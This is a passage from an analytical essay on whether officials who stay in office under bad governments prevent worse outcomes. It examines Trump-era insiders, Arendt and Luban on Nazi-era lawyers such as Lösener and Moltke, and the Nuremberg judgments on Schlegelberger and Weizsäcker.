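Much of the evidence that Kelly restrained Trump comes from Kelly himself. He told *The New York Times* in 2022 that Trump had wanted the tax authorities to investigate James Comey, the former FBI director, and others Trump saw as enemies. Kelly said he had told Trump this would be improper. A spokeswoman for Trump called the story fiction. Kelly was not a moderate on immigration. In March 2017, as homeland security secretary, he said publicly that he was considering separating children from parents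 who crossed the border illegally.

These officials stopped or delayed some things, but few of them lasted a whole term. Cohn announced his departure in March 2018 after losing an argument over steel tariffs, and Trump replaced McMaster the same month. Mattis resigned in December, after Trump ordered American troops out of Syria, and Kelly left two weeks later. The World's *Mattis letter points to 'weakest aspects' of Trump's foreign policy* (2018) summarizes Mattis's resignation letter, which set out his differences with Trump over Russia, China and the treatment of allies.

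### The anonymous official

On September 5, 2018, *The New York Times* published an unsigned article by someone it described as a senior official. The author wrote that many of Trump's appointees were working to frustrate "parts of his agenda and his worst inclinations", as DW quoted it, and told Americans that there were adults in the room. The Irish Times reprinted the article as *I am part of the resistance inside the Trump administration*. In that text, the author described a "two-track presidency", in which Trump showed a preference for autocrats while the rest of the government punished Russia and worked with allies as before.

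Outsiders could partly see the two tracks, since the administration had expelled sixty Russian officials that spring while Trump kept praising Vladimir Putin. But Trump had approved the expulsions, though reluctantly. The author gave hardly any examples readers could check, and admitted that the attempts to contain bad decisions did not always work.

In October 2020 Miles Taylor, the homeland security official who had failed to organize a joint resignation, said that he had written the article. DW had taken the author for a senior White House official, but when the article appeared Taylor was deputy chief of staff to the homeland security secretary. That was a responsible job, but it was far from the president's daily decisions and gave him a limited view of what happened in the West Wing. His department had spent the spring and summer before the article appeared separating migrant families.

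By then he had also withdrawn his main claim. In *A Warning* (2019), still anonymous, he wrote that he had been wrong about the quiet resistance, because appointees and officials were never going to steer Trump in the right direction for long. Critics on the left had reached that conclusion without serving in the administration. The Nation's *The Myth of Resistance Inside the Trump Administration* compares faith in the adults in the room to medieval remedies for the plague, and calls the adults complicit in a dangerous presidency. That judgment is too sweeping if it covers McGahn, whose refusal kept an investigation of the president going. It fits Taylor's article better, because he reassured readers that someone was in control when he was in no position to promise that.

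### Did careful lawyers make bad policies last?

Newland makes a different criticism, which applies even to officials who succeeded in softening a policy. She had thought that insisting on honesty and legality protected the Justice Department from Trump, but she came to believe that she and her colleagues had made it better able to do what he wanted.

Her main example is the ban on travelers from several mostly Muslim countries. Trump signed the first version a week after taking office. At first it kept out even permanent U.S. residents, and judges blocked it within days. The third version, from September 2017, exempted permanent residents, allowed case-by-case waivers, included two countries without Muslim majorities, and cited a review of each country's security procedures. The Supreme Court upheld it 5–4 in June 2018, relying partly on that review. In a newspaper article that Clark quotes,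 Newland wrote that department lawyers had made the bans "more technocratic and therefore harder for the courts to block".

Something similar happened at the Pentagon. In July 2017 Trump announced on Twitter that transgender people could no longer serve in the military. After formal orders arrived, Mattis set up a panel to study the issue, and in early 2018 he recommended a narrower ban that let many of those already serving stay. Courts had blocked the original ban, but in January 2019 an appeals court lifted one of the orders, partly because Mattis's plan differed from the blanket ban and had followed a proper study. The narrower ban took effect that April. Mattis's work protected some transgender people already serving, but it also helped the government keep others out.

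Newland argues that Trump was weak in 2017, when many Republicans in Congress still distrusted him, and that competent lawyers made his government look stable while he strengthened his position. As evidence, she cites the aftermath of the 2020 election, when his campaign tried to overturn the result without skilled government lawyers or leading private firms, and judges of both parties threw out its cases. She concludes that she and her colleagues should have resigned together at the beginning, but she exempts some Justice Department staff, such as prosecutors working on ordinary fraud.

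The election cases are a poor test, because the campaign had no evidence of fraud on the scale it alleged, and better lawyers could not have supplied any. Even with skilled lawyers from the full Justice Department behind him, Trump lost in the Supreme Court in 2019 over adding a citizenship question to the census, and in 2020 over ending protection for immigrants who had arrived as children. The travel ban is much better evidence, but even there a mass resignation would have helped only if the department had struggled to hire competent replacements, and there were plenty of capable conservative lawyers in 2017.

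Still, her argument changes how a moderating insider should count results. An official who gets an exemption for permanent residents can point to the people it saved from being turned away at airports. If her edit also made the policy more durable, she should count the people it keeps out for years, though she will never see their files as a result of her work. She has to ask whether the policy would have survived without her, and a lawyer who reviews orders before they reach court has more reason than most to worry that it wouldn't have.

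### The case against covert restraint

Even if the restraint worked, Cohn and Taylor were unelected officials restraining a president who had won an election. As a starting point, Wendel (2017) holds in *Government Lawyers in the Trump Administration* that a president is entitled to have officials respect and implement his policy positions, and that a government lawyer must further his lawful objectives. An official who secretly prevents this overrides voters who cannot remove her.

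Secrecy also misleads voters, because a president whose aides quietly stop his most reckless orders will look steadier than he is when he runs again. David Frum, a former speechwriter for George W. Bush, made a related complaint in *The Atlantic* about Taylor's article. He thought that officials who believed the president unfit should say so openly or use the constitutional means of removing him, and that anonymous boasting would only make Trump more suspicious and more willful.

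Scholars who defend resistance by officials mostly reply that the president is not the only democratic authority. Congress passes the laws that agencies carry out, and officials swear their oath to the Constitution, so someone who refuses an unlawful order is applying rules that elected people made. Rebecca Ingber's *Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State* (2018) argues that much of what people call resistance is legal review, reporting and consultation that someone with authority assigned to officials. She rejects both the picture of a sinister "deep state" and that of a benevolent guardian. Jennifer Nou's *Civil Servant Disobedience* (2019) compares officials' open defiance of their political superiors with civil disobedience by citizens. She thinks such defiance can sometimes be justified, partly because those superiors and the public can see it and respond.

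This is a good defense of open refusal, especially of unlawful orders, but a much weaker defense of secretly obstructing lawful ones. It might well have been a crime for Trump to remove Mueller to protect himself, so McGahn was entitled to refuse, although he should also have told Trump plainly that he was refusing. Mattis argued against killing Assad and gave the president other choices. The trade agreement, by contrast, allowed either country to withdraw by giving notice. If Cohn took the letter, he hid it from Trump and so prevented a lawful decision that Trump was entitled to make.

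James Jeffrey, who signed a public letter against Trump in 2016 and later agreed to serve as his envoy for Syria, is a clearer case. In November 2020 he told *Defense One* that his team had always played "shell games" to keep the leadership from knowing how many American troops were in Syria, which was many more than the roughly 200 Trump had agreed to leave. Jeffrey thought the policy had turned out well, and perhaps it had. But the president commands the armed forces, the withdrawal was lawful, and voters could hardly judge Trump's Syria policy if he didn't know what it was.

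Wittes is the most prominent defender of a position in between. In *How to Serve in a Trump Administration* (2016), he imagines a diplomat who is ordered to reprimand a foreign ambassador and does it mildly over tea and cookies, and officials who carry out mass deportations very slowly. Each has some discretion over how to do the work, so a mild reprimand may just be a sensible reading of the order. Deliberate delay is harder to defend, and it is hard to reconcile with Wittes's advice that officials put their objections in writing and act as though everything they do will become public. A deportation officer can follow that advice while raising a real legal doubt about a case, but not while losing the file on purpose.

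An insider can object openly without going public. In 2019 an intelligence officer reported that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president on a phone call to investigate a political rival. According to Clark, the officer first went to a CIA lawyer, then learned that White House lawyers who had helped handle the record of the call were looking into his complaint. He took it to the intelligence agencies' inspector general, under a law meant to bring urgent concerns to Congress. The public did not know his name, but his claim reached the people responsible for judging it. The House impeached Trump, and the Senate acquitted him, as it was entitled to do.

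These arguments do not rule out covert obstruction in every case. If a president were about to start a nuclear war on a whim, few people would blame an aide who hid the codes, because the disaster would be so large and there would be no time for anything else. Ending a trade agreement that requires six months' notice is far less dangerous and leaves time for other responses. McMaster, who is often counted among the adults, did not claim a general right to obstruct the president. In *At War with Ourselves* (2024), he writes that his job was to give the president options, and he criticizes Mattis and the secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, for trying to contain the president they served.

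### Who could moderate after 2025?

Trump's supporters believed that his own appointees had obstructed him in his first term, and Taylor and Jeffrey had both said so in print. When he returned to office in January 2025, he chose people who were much less likely to obstruct him. Pete Hegseth, a Fox News host and former National Guard officer, took the job Mattis had held. The new attorney general, Pam Bondi, had defended Trump at his first impeachment trial. Several news organizations reported that interviewers asked applicants for lesser posts about the 2020 election and the attack on the Capitol.

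Trump also weakened the posts from which other officials could object. On his first day back in office he revived a plan to make career officials in policy jobs easier to fire, which the government's personnel office estimated would cover about 50,000 posts. In his first week he fired about seventeen inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside departments. In February Hegseth dismissed the senior lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want "roadblocks" to the commander in chief's orders. In April Trump ordered an investigation of Taylor.

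The remaining moderators were therefore mostly lower down and had less protection. In September 2025, for example, prosecutors under Erik Siebert, the US attorney in eastern Virginia, told the department that they lacked the evidence to charge Letitia James, the New York attorney general who had sued Trump for fraud. According to Executive Functions' *How Should a DOJ Political Appointee Think About a Trump-Weaponized DOJ?*, Bondi and her deputy, Todd Blanche, reportedly defended Siebert's decision, but Trump called for his removal and Siebert resigned. Within two days Trump had announced a replacement, Lindsey Halligan, one of his former defense lawyers. She obtained an indictment of James in October. A judge threw it out in November because Halligan had been unlawfully appointed.

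Bondi's part in this suggests that Trump had not removed every source of restraint. She was chosen for loyalty, yet she reportedly tried to stop a weak prosecution, and she may have stopped others that nobody has heard about. Cohn's story took a year to come out, so it is too early to say how much officials have secretly restrained Trump in his second term. But Siebert's refusal delayed the James indictment by a few weeks, whereas McGahn's had kept Mueller in place for the rest of his investigation.

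The Executive Functions article says the usual defense of staying may be sound, because an appointee may be "blocking mischief that will never be known". Its author has defended that argument before, but warns that it invites self-delusion and that conditions can become bad enough to outweigh it. Appointees also compete to show loyalty, hope for promotion, and expect their friends to shun them if they resign in protest. Those pressures make it harder to act on a private objection, even for someone who took the job intending to.

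## Did any official in Nazi Germany do good by staying?

After 1945, long before the Trump administration, many German civil servants claimed that they had stayed in their posts under Hitler to prevent something worse. The best-known attack on this defense is Arendt's *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, a lecture that The Montréal Review reprinted in 2023. She gave it at Boston's Ford Hall Forum in March 1964, as The Harvard Crimson reported at the time. She had fled Germany in 1933 and had recently covered the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organized the transport of Jews to the death camps.

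### Arendt's argument

The officials she had in mind said they had kept their jobs to soften things and help at least some people. They argued that those who withdrew had shirked responsibility and thought only of their own souls.

Arendt begins her answer in 1933, with the policy the Nazis called "coordination", which brought every organization from the civil service to the local choir under party control. The storm troopers' violence outraged her but did not surprise her. She was surprised that many of her friends changed their opinions almost overnight, less from fear than because the Nazis were winning and they did not trust their own judgment against that success. So the people who decided to stay and do good were relying on their judgment at a time when the people around them were losing theirs.

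Officials also said that someone else would have done the work if they had not. Arendt accepts this as a description of bureaucracy, where every employee is a replaceable cog. But she argues that a court tries a person and can ask him why he became a cog or remained one.

Arendt's central claim, which Luban repeated in 2016, is that obedience is support. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, her book on the trial, she writes that politics is not like the nursery, because a child has to obey, while an adult who carries out a policy is helping the government that made it. In Luban's reconstruction, she asks what would have happened if all the officials who later claimed to have opposed Hitler had gone home in 1933. They would not have needed to protest and risk being sent to a concentration camp. She thinks the regime would have collapsed without them.

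Obedience also has the effect on colleagues that Luban warns about, because an opponent who works as usual looks just like a supporter. In January 1942 Eichmann attended the Wannsee conference, where senior officials planned the murder of Europe's Jews. By his own account, he felt free of guilt when he saw that none of them objected.

Arendt says that people who choose a lesser evil "forget very quickly that they chose evil." She also thinks the Nazis deliberately used the lesser-evil argument to train officials and the public to accept evil. The Nazis introduced measures against Jews gradually, and at each stage people cooperated, arguing that refusing would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible.

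Her one concession is that staying might have made sense as preparation for an early coup, because only insiders can overthrow a totalitarian government unless it loses a war. But most people who used this defense were career civil servants rather than conspirators. They had worked for the Weimar Republic before Hitler and went on to work for West Germany after him.

She also limits the argument's scope, which her critics sometimes overlook. Most of it applies to totalitarian governments, where even a sports journalist has to openly accept the ruling principles. An ordinary dictatorship persecutes its political opponents but may leave other kinds of work alone. She does not say every official in a bad government should resign.

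Several of these steps are claims about what happens to people who stay. Luban tests those claims on two lawyers who had unusually strong grounds for saying they had done some good.

### Lösener and the definition of a Jew

Bernhard Lösener joined the Nazi Party in 1930 and spent ten years at the Interior Ministry's "Jewish desk" as its legal specialist on the persecution of Jews. On the night of September 13, 1935, his superior phoned and told him to fly to Nuremberg, where Hitler wanted to announce new race laws at the party rally. By Lösener's account, nobody had drafted the laws, so a small team wrote four versions over two days and Hitler chose the mildest. Historians doubt that the work was so improvised, because the ministry had been preparing such laws for some time and nobody has found the four drafts.

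The Nuremberg Laws took citizenship from Jews and banned marriage and sexual relations between them and other Germans. Lösener fought over whom the laws would cover. The 1933 rule that drove Jews out of the civil service had counted anyone with one Jewish grandparent as a Jew. Party radicals now wanted to count anyone with one Jewish great-grandparent, and the Nazi propagandist Julius Streicher wanted to count anyone with any Jewish ancestor. The decree of November 1935 counted people with at least three Jewish grandparents, or with two if they practiced Judaism. Lösener thought this was the best compromise he could have got.

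Lösener estimated that keeping half-Jews out of the laws protected 100,000 people whom the laws would otherwise have covered. The law professor Rebecca Roiphe, reviewing Luban's article for Jotwell, restates this as 100,000 lives saved, which is a larger claim.

He argued only in terms he thought Nazis would accept. He told them, for example, that a broad definition might turn every family with a Jewish relative against the regime. He never appealed to humanity, because he thought anyone who spoke to Hitler about pity had already lost. Later he worked to protect Jews married to non-Jews, and he believed he had persuaded Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, to exempt them from deportation. He estimated that the exemption saved 20,000 lives.

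Lösener's worst compromise came after the mass murders had begun. He drafted a letter, which his superior Wilhelm Stuckart signed, proposing to sterilize all half-Jews. Lösener later said that this was the only way to save them from death, because the proposal had to appeal to Reinhard Heydrich, Himmler's deputy. He also said that he and Stuckart had first checked that sterilizing so many people was technically impossible. If that is true, the letter was a delaying tactic, but it would have helped to start an atrocity if they had misjudged what was possible.

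Shortly before Christmas 1941, Lösener learned that the SS had murdered German Jews deported to Riga, and he asked for a transfer. When Stuckart told him that the killings were being carried out on orders from the highest level, Lösener pointed to his chest and said that there was a judge in there who told him what to do. But he did not start his new job for fifteen months, and until then he kept handling the Jewish desk's most urgent business. His stated reason for leaving was to protect his reputation, because his name was so closely tied to Jewish policy that he feared people would connect him with the killings. He wanted the ministry to publicize his transfer as widely as possible.

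In 1944 he sheltered a fugitive from the failed plot to kill Hitler. The Gestapo arrested him for it, and he would probably have been executed if the war had lasted longer.

### How much of Lösener's account holds up?

Most of this comes from Lösener's own memoir, written in 1950, and his testimony at Stuckart's trial. Supporters of Hans Globke published the memoir in 1961, after Lösener's death, because Globke had worked with Lösener on Jewish policy and was by then chief of staff to the West German chancellor. They had an obvious interest in a story about officials who had secretly resisted.

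Lösener also left things out. He said that he had joined the party despite its antisemitism and had reached the Jewish desk by accident. But in 1931 he gave a public speech on "Races and the Jewish Question" and boasted that most of his 450 listeners had joined the party as a result. The historian Cornelia Essner thinks the speech got him the job. Luban still believes that persecution repelled Lösener. In 1935 and 1936 Lösener wrote, in official and professional publications, that the laws should lead to peaceful coexistence and did not rank one race above the other. This was still racism, but it was far from the party's line, so he did not invent his milder views after the war.

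Luban has five doubts about the good that Lösener claimed to have done. One is that the numbers behind the claim come from race registries and census tables, and an exemption on paper did not guarantee safety. Only about 20,000 Jews survived inside Germany, many of them in hiding. Himmler may also have spared the mixed marriages for reasons unrelated to Lösener. The point about Himmler is strong, but the survival figure is weaker evidence because it mostly counts people whom the regime classed as Jews. Most of those it classed as half-Jews in Germany did survive, although many had to do forced labor. So the distinction between half-Jews and Jews that Lösener defended probably mattered a great deal to the people it protected, but how much he did to preserve it is much less certain.

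Second, the regime would very likely have turned on the half-Jews if it had won the war or fought on for longer. Lösener could not have known in 1935 that it would fall before it did. He may have delayed this long enough for them to survive, but that was partly luck.

The third doubt is whether Lösener's replacement would have been worse. Lösener was sure that a party zealot would have taken his job. But Stuckart would have chosen the successor, and Stuckart was to some degree on Lösener's side. In fact, Stuckart complained that Lösener's "cramped" obsession with the Nuremberg Laws annoyed people and kept the two of them from achieving more.

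The fourth doubt seems the most serious. Lösener describes occasional fights over definitions and exemptions, but not what he did during the rest of his ten years in the post. The ordinary work of a Jewish desk under Hitler was almost certainly harmful, and without an account of it nobody can say whether he did more good than harm. Finally, his presence may have helped make the regime look normal.

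Luban does not conclude from this that Lösener should have left. He grants that staying may have saved thousands of people, whom Lösener could not have helped from outside. But he thinks staying was much less obviously right than Lösener made it sound.

### Moltke and the laws of war

Count Helmuth James von Moltke never joined the Nazi Party. He came from Germany's most famous military family, and the name probably protected him for years. In the 1930s he practiced law in Berlin, where his firm helped Jews and others leave the country. He considered emigrating to England because he felt that a lawyer in Germany "cannot help aiding those whose spirit is governing this country". Arendt would later say something close to this. But in 1939 Moltke joined the Abwehr, the military intelligence service, as an adviser on international law. Its chief, Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, and several of his officers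 opposed Hitler.

Moltke's job was to get the armed forces to obey international law, and his letters to his wife, Freya, describe his efforts. In March 1940 he lost an argument in a large meeting and asked for his dissent to be recorded. This brought the matter to an admiral, whom Moltke persuaded in five minutes and who agreed to put it to Hitler. The next evening an order arrived from Hitler that adopted Moltke's conclusion. His biographers believe that it concerned the shooting of French prisoners. He told Freya that many foreign women had her husband to thank that their own husbands were still alive. In September 1941 he helped to stop a plan to send 500 Jewish hostages to their deaths for each German soldier killed.

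Moltke's other successes were brief. At a meeting in November 1941, he stood alone against 24 officials over a decree on the Jews, and wrote that he had halted it for the moment. Luban counts this among the times Moltke won over his superiors. But on November 25, less than three weeks after the meeting, Lösener's ministry issued the decree under the citizenship law Lösener had helped to write. It took citizenship from German Jews abroad, including those the regime had deported. In 1942 Moltke shamed his superior into signing an objection, probably to Hitler's order to kill captured commandos, but the order stood. In 1943 he delayed the conscription of Dutch, Belgian and French civilians for forced labor, and was pleased to have given a great many people ten more days of normal life. According to his colleague Wilhelm Wengler, Moltke used to say that anyone who wanted to see his proposals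 carried out had better not work there.

Outside the office he brought together a secret group, now known as the Kreisau Circle, to plan for a Germany without Hitler. The Gestapo arrested him in January 1944 for warning someone about an informer, and the regime executed him a year later.

Moltke's letters are better evidence than Lösener's memoir because he wrote them at the time, to his wife, and not to prepare a defense. They still give only his side, and he could not always know why a decision had gone his way. The letters also show that he worried about what staying was doing to him. In October 1941, as the deportation of Berlin's Jews began, he asked how anyone could know of such things and still walk around free. He feared that he had let himself be corrupted, because he now responded to atrocities by thinking about what he might do instead of acting.

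### Is Arendt too absolute?

Luban began his study inclined to agree with Arendt and ended it convinced that she was "quite wrong" to rule out staying. He disagrees partly with her picture of everyone going home. If everyone had, the regime might well have fallen, but very few people were ever going to. An official deciding alone in 1935 or 1939 could not count on the others, and Luban finds no sign that either man's resignation would have led anyone else to follow.

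Luban also thinks neither man lost his moral judgment. This seems right about Moltke, who noticed the danger in himself and kept objecting. It is harder to accept about Lösener, who said he had regarded the Nuremberg Laws as an outrage every minute he spent drafting them, yet also called the result a great success. He wrote that the laws had given Jews "a solid foundation for the future", and that the horrors came later in spite of them. That sounds like a man who had half forgotten that he had chosen an evil. Luban calls it self-deception and attributes it to a lawyer's exaggerated faith in rules. But Arendt distrusted people who rely on rules, because such people change when the rules do. Lösener had also joined the party out of conviction and given speeches on race before he was appointed, so it proves fairly little that his principles survived ten years in the job.

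Officials who stay risk making the regime look normal, but Moltke's example helps Luban's case here because an official who objects aloud shows his colleagues that objecting is possible. Moltke noticed that when one man took a stand, others often followed. Luban connects this with the psychologist Serge Moscovici's research on how a consistent minority can influence a majority. The effect is real but modest. In Moscovici's best-known experiment, two actors in a group of six kept calling blue slides green, and the other four agreed with them about 8 percent of the time.

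But only Moltke's colleagues heard his objections. Friedrich Reck-Malleczewen, a conservative who loathed Hitler, wrote in his diary the day after the July 1944 bomb plot that such men had covered for the regime's crimes for years. He included Moltke, who had taken no part in the plot and was already in prison. Arendt agreed with Reck's verdict on the resisters, while Luban calls it unjust. Luban admits, though, that if an enemy of the regime who followed the news closely could misread Moltke so badly, ordinary Germans probably did too. He still judges that the lives saved far outweighed this harm. His judgment is reasonable, but it is also a guess, because nobody can count the Germans who felt reassured.

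He concludes that staying can be right when an official has enough room to maneuver and a real prospect of making things less bad, but only if the official actually resists. Where there is no such room, he thinks Arendt is right and it is time to leave.

### Looking at the law instead of the lawyer

Bilsky and Davidson (2021), in *Legal Ethics in Authoritarian Legality*, accept Luban's question of whether a lawyer can do any good by staying, but object that he looks for the answer only in the lawyer's own office, among his allies and the people he saved. When Luban discusses making a regime look normal, he mostly means normal to colleagues and acquaintances. Bilsky and Davidson think the important audience is far larger and includes the general public, businesses, foreign banks and the perpetrators.

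Ernst Fraenkel, a German-Jewish lawyer, described Nazi Germany as a "dual state". The Normative State kept the ordinary courts, contracts and property rights that businesses needed. The Prerogative State used arbitrary power against anyone the regime saw as a threat, and it could take over any case. Lösener won his victories in the Normative State, but Himmler and Heydrich, who ran the Prerogative State, could ignore him. His careful definitions also made the persecution look more like ordinary law.

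Bilsky and Davidson then ask whether Lösener's softer version helped the German public to accept the persecution. A broader law would have hit many more families, and might have provoked opposition. They offer no direct evidence for this, but Lösener's own account contains some, because he argued to the Nazis that a broad definition would turn families against the regime. If he was right, then by narrowing the definition he also spared the regime those enemies. Newland had the same worry about her edits to the travel ban, though the stakes were far lower.

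It is very uncertain how much opposition he might have prevented. In early 1943 non-Jewish wives gathered in the Rosenstrasse in Berlin to demand the return of their Jewish husbands. The regime released the men, but historians disagree about whether the protest was the reason. It would also have been a terrible gamble to let the regime persecute another 100,000 people in the hope that their relatives would rebel.

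Bilsky and Davidson ask whether Moltke's section, a military office full of respected international lawyers, helped soldiers and civilians to believe that atrocities were not systematic. It may have, but few Germans can have known what the section did. The regime also had plenty of other lawyers. Stuckart and Globke wrote a commentary on the Nuremberg Laws that openly rejected human equality, and they would have given the persecution a legal form without Lösener's help. So staying did carry the harm that Bilsky and Davidson identify, but one lawyer probably contributed little to it unless his particular skill made a measure acceptable.

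Their most convincing example is a third man, Georg Konrad Morgen, an SS judge who investigated corruption among concentration camp staff. Morgen believed in justice and had real power over SS officers, but he accepted the execution of 8,000 Soviet prisoners of war at Buchenwald as legal. When he discovered the gas chambers, he thought of telling the foreign press, then persuaded himself that he could do more by staying and prosecuting the officers in charge for theft and unauthorized murders. The plan failed. Morgen had judged how much he could do by the cases he could bring, and had forgotten that his superiors could protect the camp commanders whenever they wanted. His case supports Arendt's warning about judgment far better than Lösener's or Moltke's does.

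Fraenkel himself helped people as a lawyer outside the government. In the first years of Nazi rule, he defended political clients in private practice and tried to keep their cases in the ordinary courts. An acquittal could be dangerous, because the Gestapo might seize the client afterwards. So he sometimes preferred to lose, and even advised clients to confess to things they had not done, since prison was safer than a concentration camp. He used what he had learned to write *The Dual State*, published abroad in 1941, in which he exposed the system instead of making it look respectable.

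Bilsky and Davidson think the choice between staying and leaving is harder for lawyers than for other officials, because legal work gives a regime more support and also offers more ways to resist it. They doubt that any general answer is possible, and they do not say that Lösener or Moltke should have left.

### What two cases can show

Luban says that his two lawyers are not representative. But one good example is enough to refute the claim that nobody could do good by staying, and Moltke is one. If the letters are even roughly accurate, prisoners lived because he stayed in his post, and his work there was an effort to prevent crimes. Lösener is a weaker example, because the account omits the harm he did in ten years of routine work.

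But Arendt was mainly attacking an excuse that thousands of civil servants had used, and two cases cannot show how often it was true. Luban chose men who could plausibly claim to have saved people. Officials who stayed with the same hopes and achieved nothing left historians little to write about. Moltke also had a famous name, sympathetic superiors, permission to travel and accurate news of the war, and few other officials had even two of these.

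The result is also hard to apply to other governments. Luban draws conclusions about milder governments from Hitler's. Roiphe replies in Jotwell that the degree of evil has to count, and that Arendt may have been so strict because Nazi Germany was so extreme. That fits the limits Arendt set on her own argument. A milder government usually lets an official do more good from inside, but it also lets them do more after leaving. Newland could criticize the government publicly once she had left. Moltke could not have done so in Germany in 1939, so he gave up much less by staying than she did.

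## How have courts and historians judged the claim to have prevented worse?

Lösener told his story as a witness and in a memoir. More senior officials told theirs as defendants, and judges had to assess their claims. A court can find that the official did not prevent anything worse. It can also believe him and still convict him, because saving some people does not entitle him to help kill others. Or it can convict him but give him a lighter sentence for his efforts. People who cite these trials often confuse the three findings and take a conviction as proof that the official did no good.

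### Schlegelberger and the worse man

Franz Schlegelberger became the senior civil servant in the German Justice Ministry in 1931. He ran it as acting minister from January 1941, when the minister died, until he resigned in August 1942. In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg tried him together with other German jurists.

Schlegelberger said that Himmler's police were constantly trying to take over the work of the courts, and that if he had resigned, a worse man would have replaced him. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal found "much truth" in this. Brutality increased after he left, according to Famous Trials' *A Commentary on the Justice Trial*. Within weeks his successor, Otto Thierack, agreed to hand whole categories of prisoners to the SS to be worked to death. Even before that agreement, the police had been harsher than the courts. Schlegelberger learned from a letter about Polish civilians,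 in the trial record at Harvard Law School (1947), that courts sometimes gave two or three years in prison for an offense that the police might punish with death.

But the judges also looked at what Schlegelberger had done in office to keep the worse man out. Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German history education site, reproduces their findings. He wrote the draft behind the December 1941 law against Poles and Jews in the annexed eastern territories. He signed the "Night and Fog" decree of February 1942, under which German courts secretly tried suspected resisters from occupied countries. In April 1942 he took up the Interior Ministry's idea of sterilizing half-Jews, which Lösener later called a delaying tactic. He proposed that those who could have children should choose between sterilization and deportation.

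Two smaller cases are more revealing because Schlegelberger had a court decision to defend in each. In the first, a court had sent Markus Luftglas, an elderly Jewish man, to prison for hoarding eggs. Hitler wanted him dead, so Schlegelberger handed him to the Gestapo, who killed him. In the second, a judge had convicted a policeman named Klinzmann of beating a prisoner who was later sentenced to death. After Himmler protested, Schlegelberger canceled the punishment and had the conviction struck from the record.

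The tribunal concluded that he and his colleagues had kept the ministry in Hitler's favor by doing the "dirty work" themselves. The survivors of these courts could take little comfort from the fact that the police killed more people. The judges also thought that murder by a court does a harm that open murder does not, because it corrupts the law. They also suggested that killing by the courts had encouraged killing by the police. The conviction doesn't depend on this last claim, which is doubtful because the SS had already shot hundreds of thousands of people in Poland and the Soviet Union and hardly needed the example.

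In 1933 Schlegelberger told the cabinet that it should not impose the death penalty retroactively for the Reichstag fire, and at his last meeting with Hitler he pleaded for the independence of judges. *Legal Order as Motive and Mask* (2011) recounts several explanations historians give for why such jurists served the regime. Lothar Gruchmann, a historian of the ministry, thought that it made concessions to preserve its role and thereby became an instrument of the regime. His explanation fits the Klinzmann case well. The judge there had shown the independence that Schlegelberger said he was protecting, and Schlegelberger overruled him to please Himmler.

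His lawyer told the Nuernberg Military Tribunal that the BBC had said, when he retired, that the last judge in Germany had disappeared. The tribunal thought he did not deserve this reputation. The reputation may also have been part of the harm, if it led people abroad to assume that the ministry he ran still observed the law.

The judges called Schlegelberger a tragic character and believed that he "loathed the evil that he did", but they gave him life imprisonment, the heaviest sentence in the trial. The American authorities released him in 1950 because of his health, and he lived for another twenty years.

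### Weizsäcker's "no objection"

Ernst von Weizsäcker was the top career official at the German Foreign Office from April 1938 until the spring of 1943, second only to the minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop. He said he had only pretended to cooperate while working with the opposition to prevent the war and later to end it.

The American judges who tried Ernst von Weizsäcker noted in their *Judgment* of April 1949 that even the guiltiest defendant can claim to have meant "no" when he said "yes". They therefore wanted corroboration and found some. In the summer of 1938, Weizsäcker had told Ribbentrop in writing that Germany would lose a European war. The diary of Ulrich von Hassell, whom the regime executed after the July 1944 plot, also recorded Weizsäcker's worry that the British had not made it clear enough that they would fight.

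The evidence on the deportation of Jews was much worse for Weizsäcker. In March 1942 Eichmann asked whether the Foreign Office objected to his sending 1,000 Jews from France to Auschwitz, and his office then asked to add 5,000 more. The draft reply stated that the ministry had no misgivings. Weizsäcker changed this to "no objections" and initialed it. He told the court he had probably reasoned that these people might be safer in the east, since they were already in internment camps and the Germans were shooting hostages. The judges did not assume he knew about the gas chambers, but he had received reports of the mass shootings in the east, and they were sure he knew that deportation meant death.

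Weizsäcker gave two reasons for staying. He could pass information between opposition groups and keep their members in useful posts, and he could perhaps help negotiate a peace. The judges wrote, "We believe him." They ruled that his reasons should count in mitigation but were no defense, because an official may not consent to murder now in the hope of getting rid of the chief murderer later. His son Carl Friedrich, one of the physicists who later gave a similar account of Germany's atomic research, testified that his father thought a public protest would make him a martyr without helping the Jews. His father may well have been right about that, but Eichmann had asked for an internal opinion, and Weizsäcker could have objected without protesting in public.

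The court did not treat staying in office as a crime in itself. It acquitted Weizsäcker over the regime's 1940 expulsion of some 7,400 Jews from southwest Germany into France because he had neither started it nor carried it out. It also acquitted him over a plan to strip Dutch Jews of their nationality, because a legal opinion he had requested helped to stop it. But the court did not let that success offset the deportation of the 6,000 people from France. It judged each act separately, although moderating insiders usually defend their time in office as a whole.

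One of the three judges, Leon Powers, disagreed about the deportation of the 6,000. He thought the Foreign Office could object only on grounds of foreign policy, and that since there were none, "no objection" merely stated a fact. In Military Tribunal IV's *United States v Weizsaecker* (1949), the majority replied that the Foreign Office was the only ministry responsible for advising on international law, and that the deportation plainly violated it, so Weizsäcker had a duty to say so. In their view, he would have been innocent if he had objected and the SS had gone ahead anyway, and it was pointless to ask whether an objection would have worked.

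Powers was probably right that objecting would have changed little, because Hitler and the SS had already decided on the deportations. But this also weakens the case for signing. Weizsäcker gave his approval to keep a post from which he hoped to do good, but he did not try to do any in this matter. The judges recognized that repeated objections might have cost him the post, but he had not made even one.

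He was first sentenced to seven years. In December 1949 the tribunal reduced this to five because two of the judges had decided that his part in the seizure of Czechoslovakia was too small for a conviction. The reduction was not credit for resistance. The presiding judge, William Christianson, dissented. The two judges upheld the conviction over the deportations. Nobody knows how much the mitigation had already shortened the original sentence. He left prison in October 1950.

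Historians have since become less sympathetic. The German Foreign Office commissioned a history of its conduct, *Das Amt und die Vergangenheit* (2010), by Eckart Conze, Norbert Frei, Peter Hayes and Moshe Zimmermann. They concluded that the ministry had actively helped to persecute the Jews, and that former diplomats had used Weizsäcker's defense to create a legend that the ministry had resisted. Some specialists, including Johannes Hürter, thought the book exaggerated how much of the persecution the ministry had initiated, but that dispute does not change the evidence of the March 1942 letter.

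### Was Vichy a shield?

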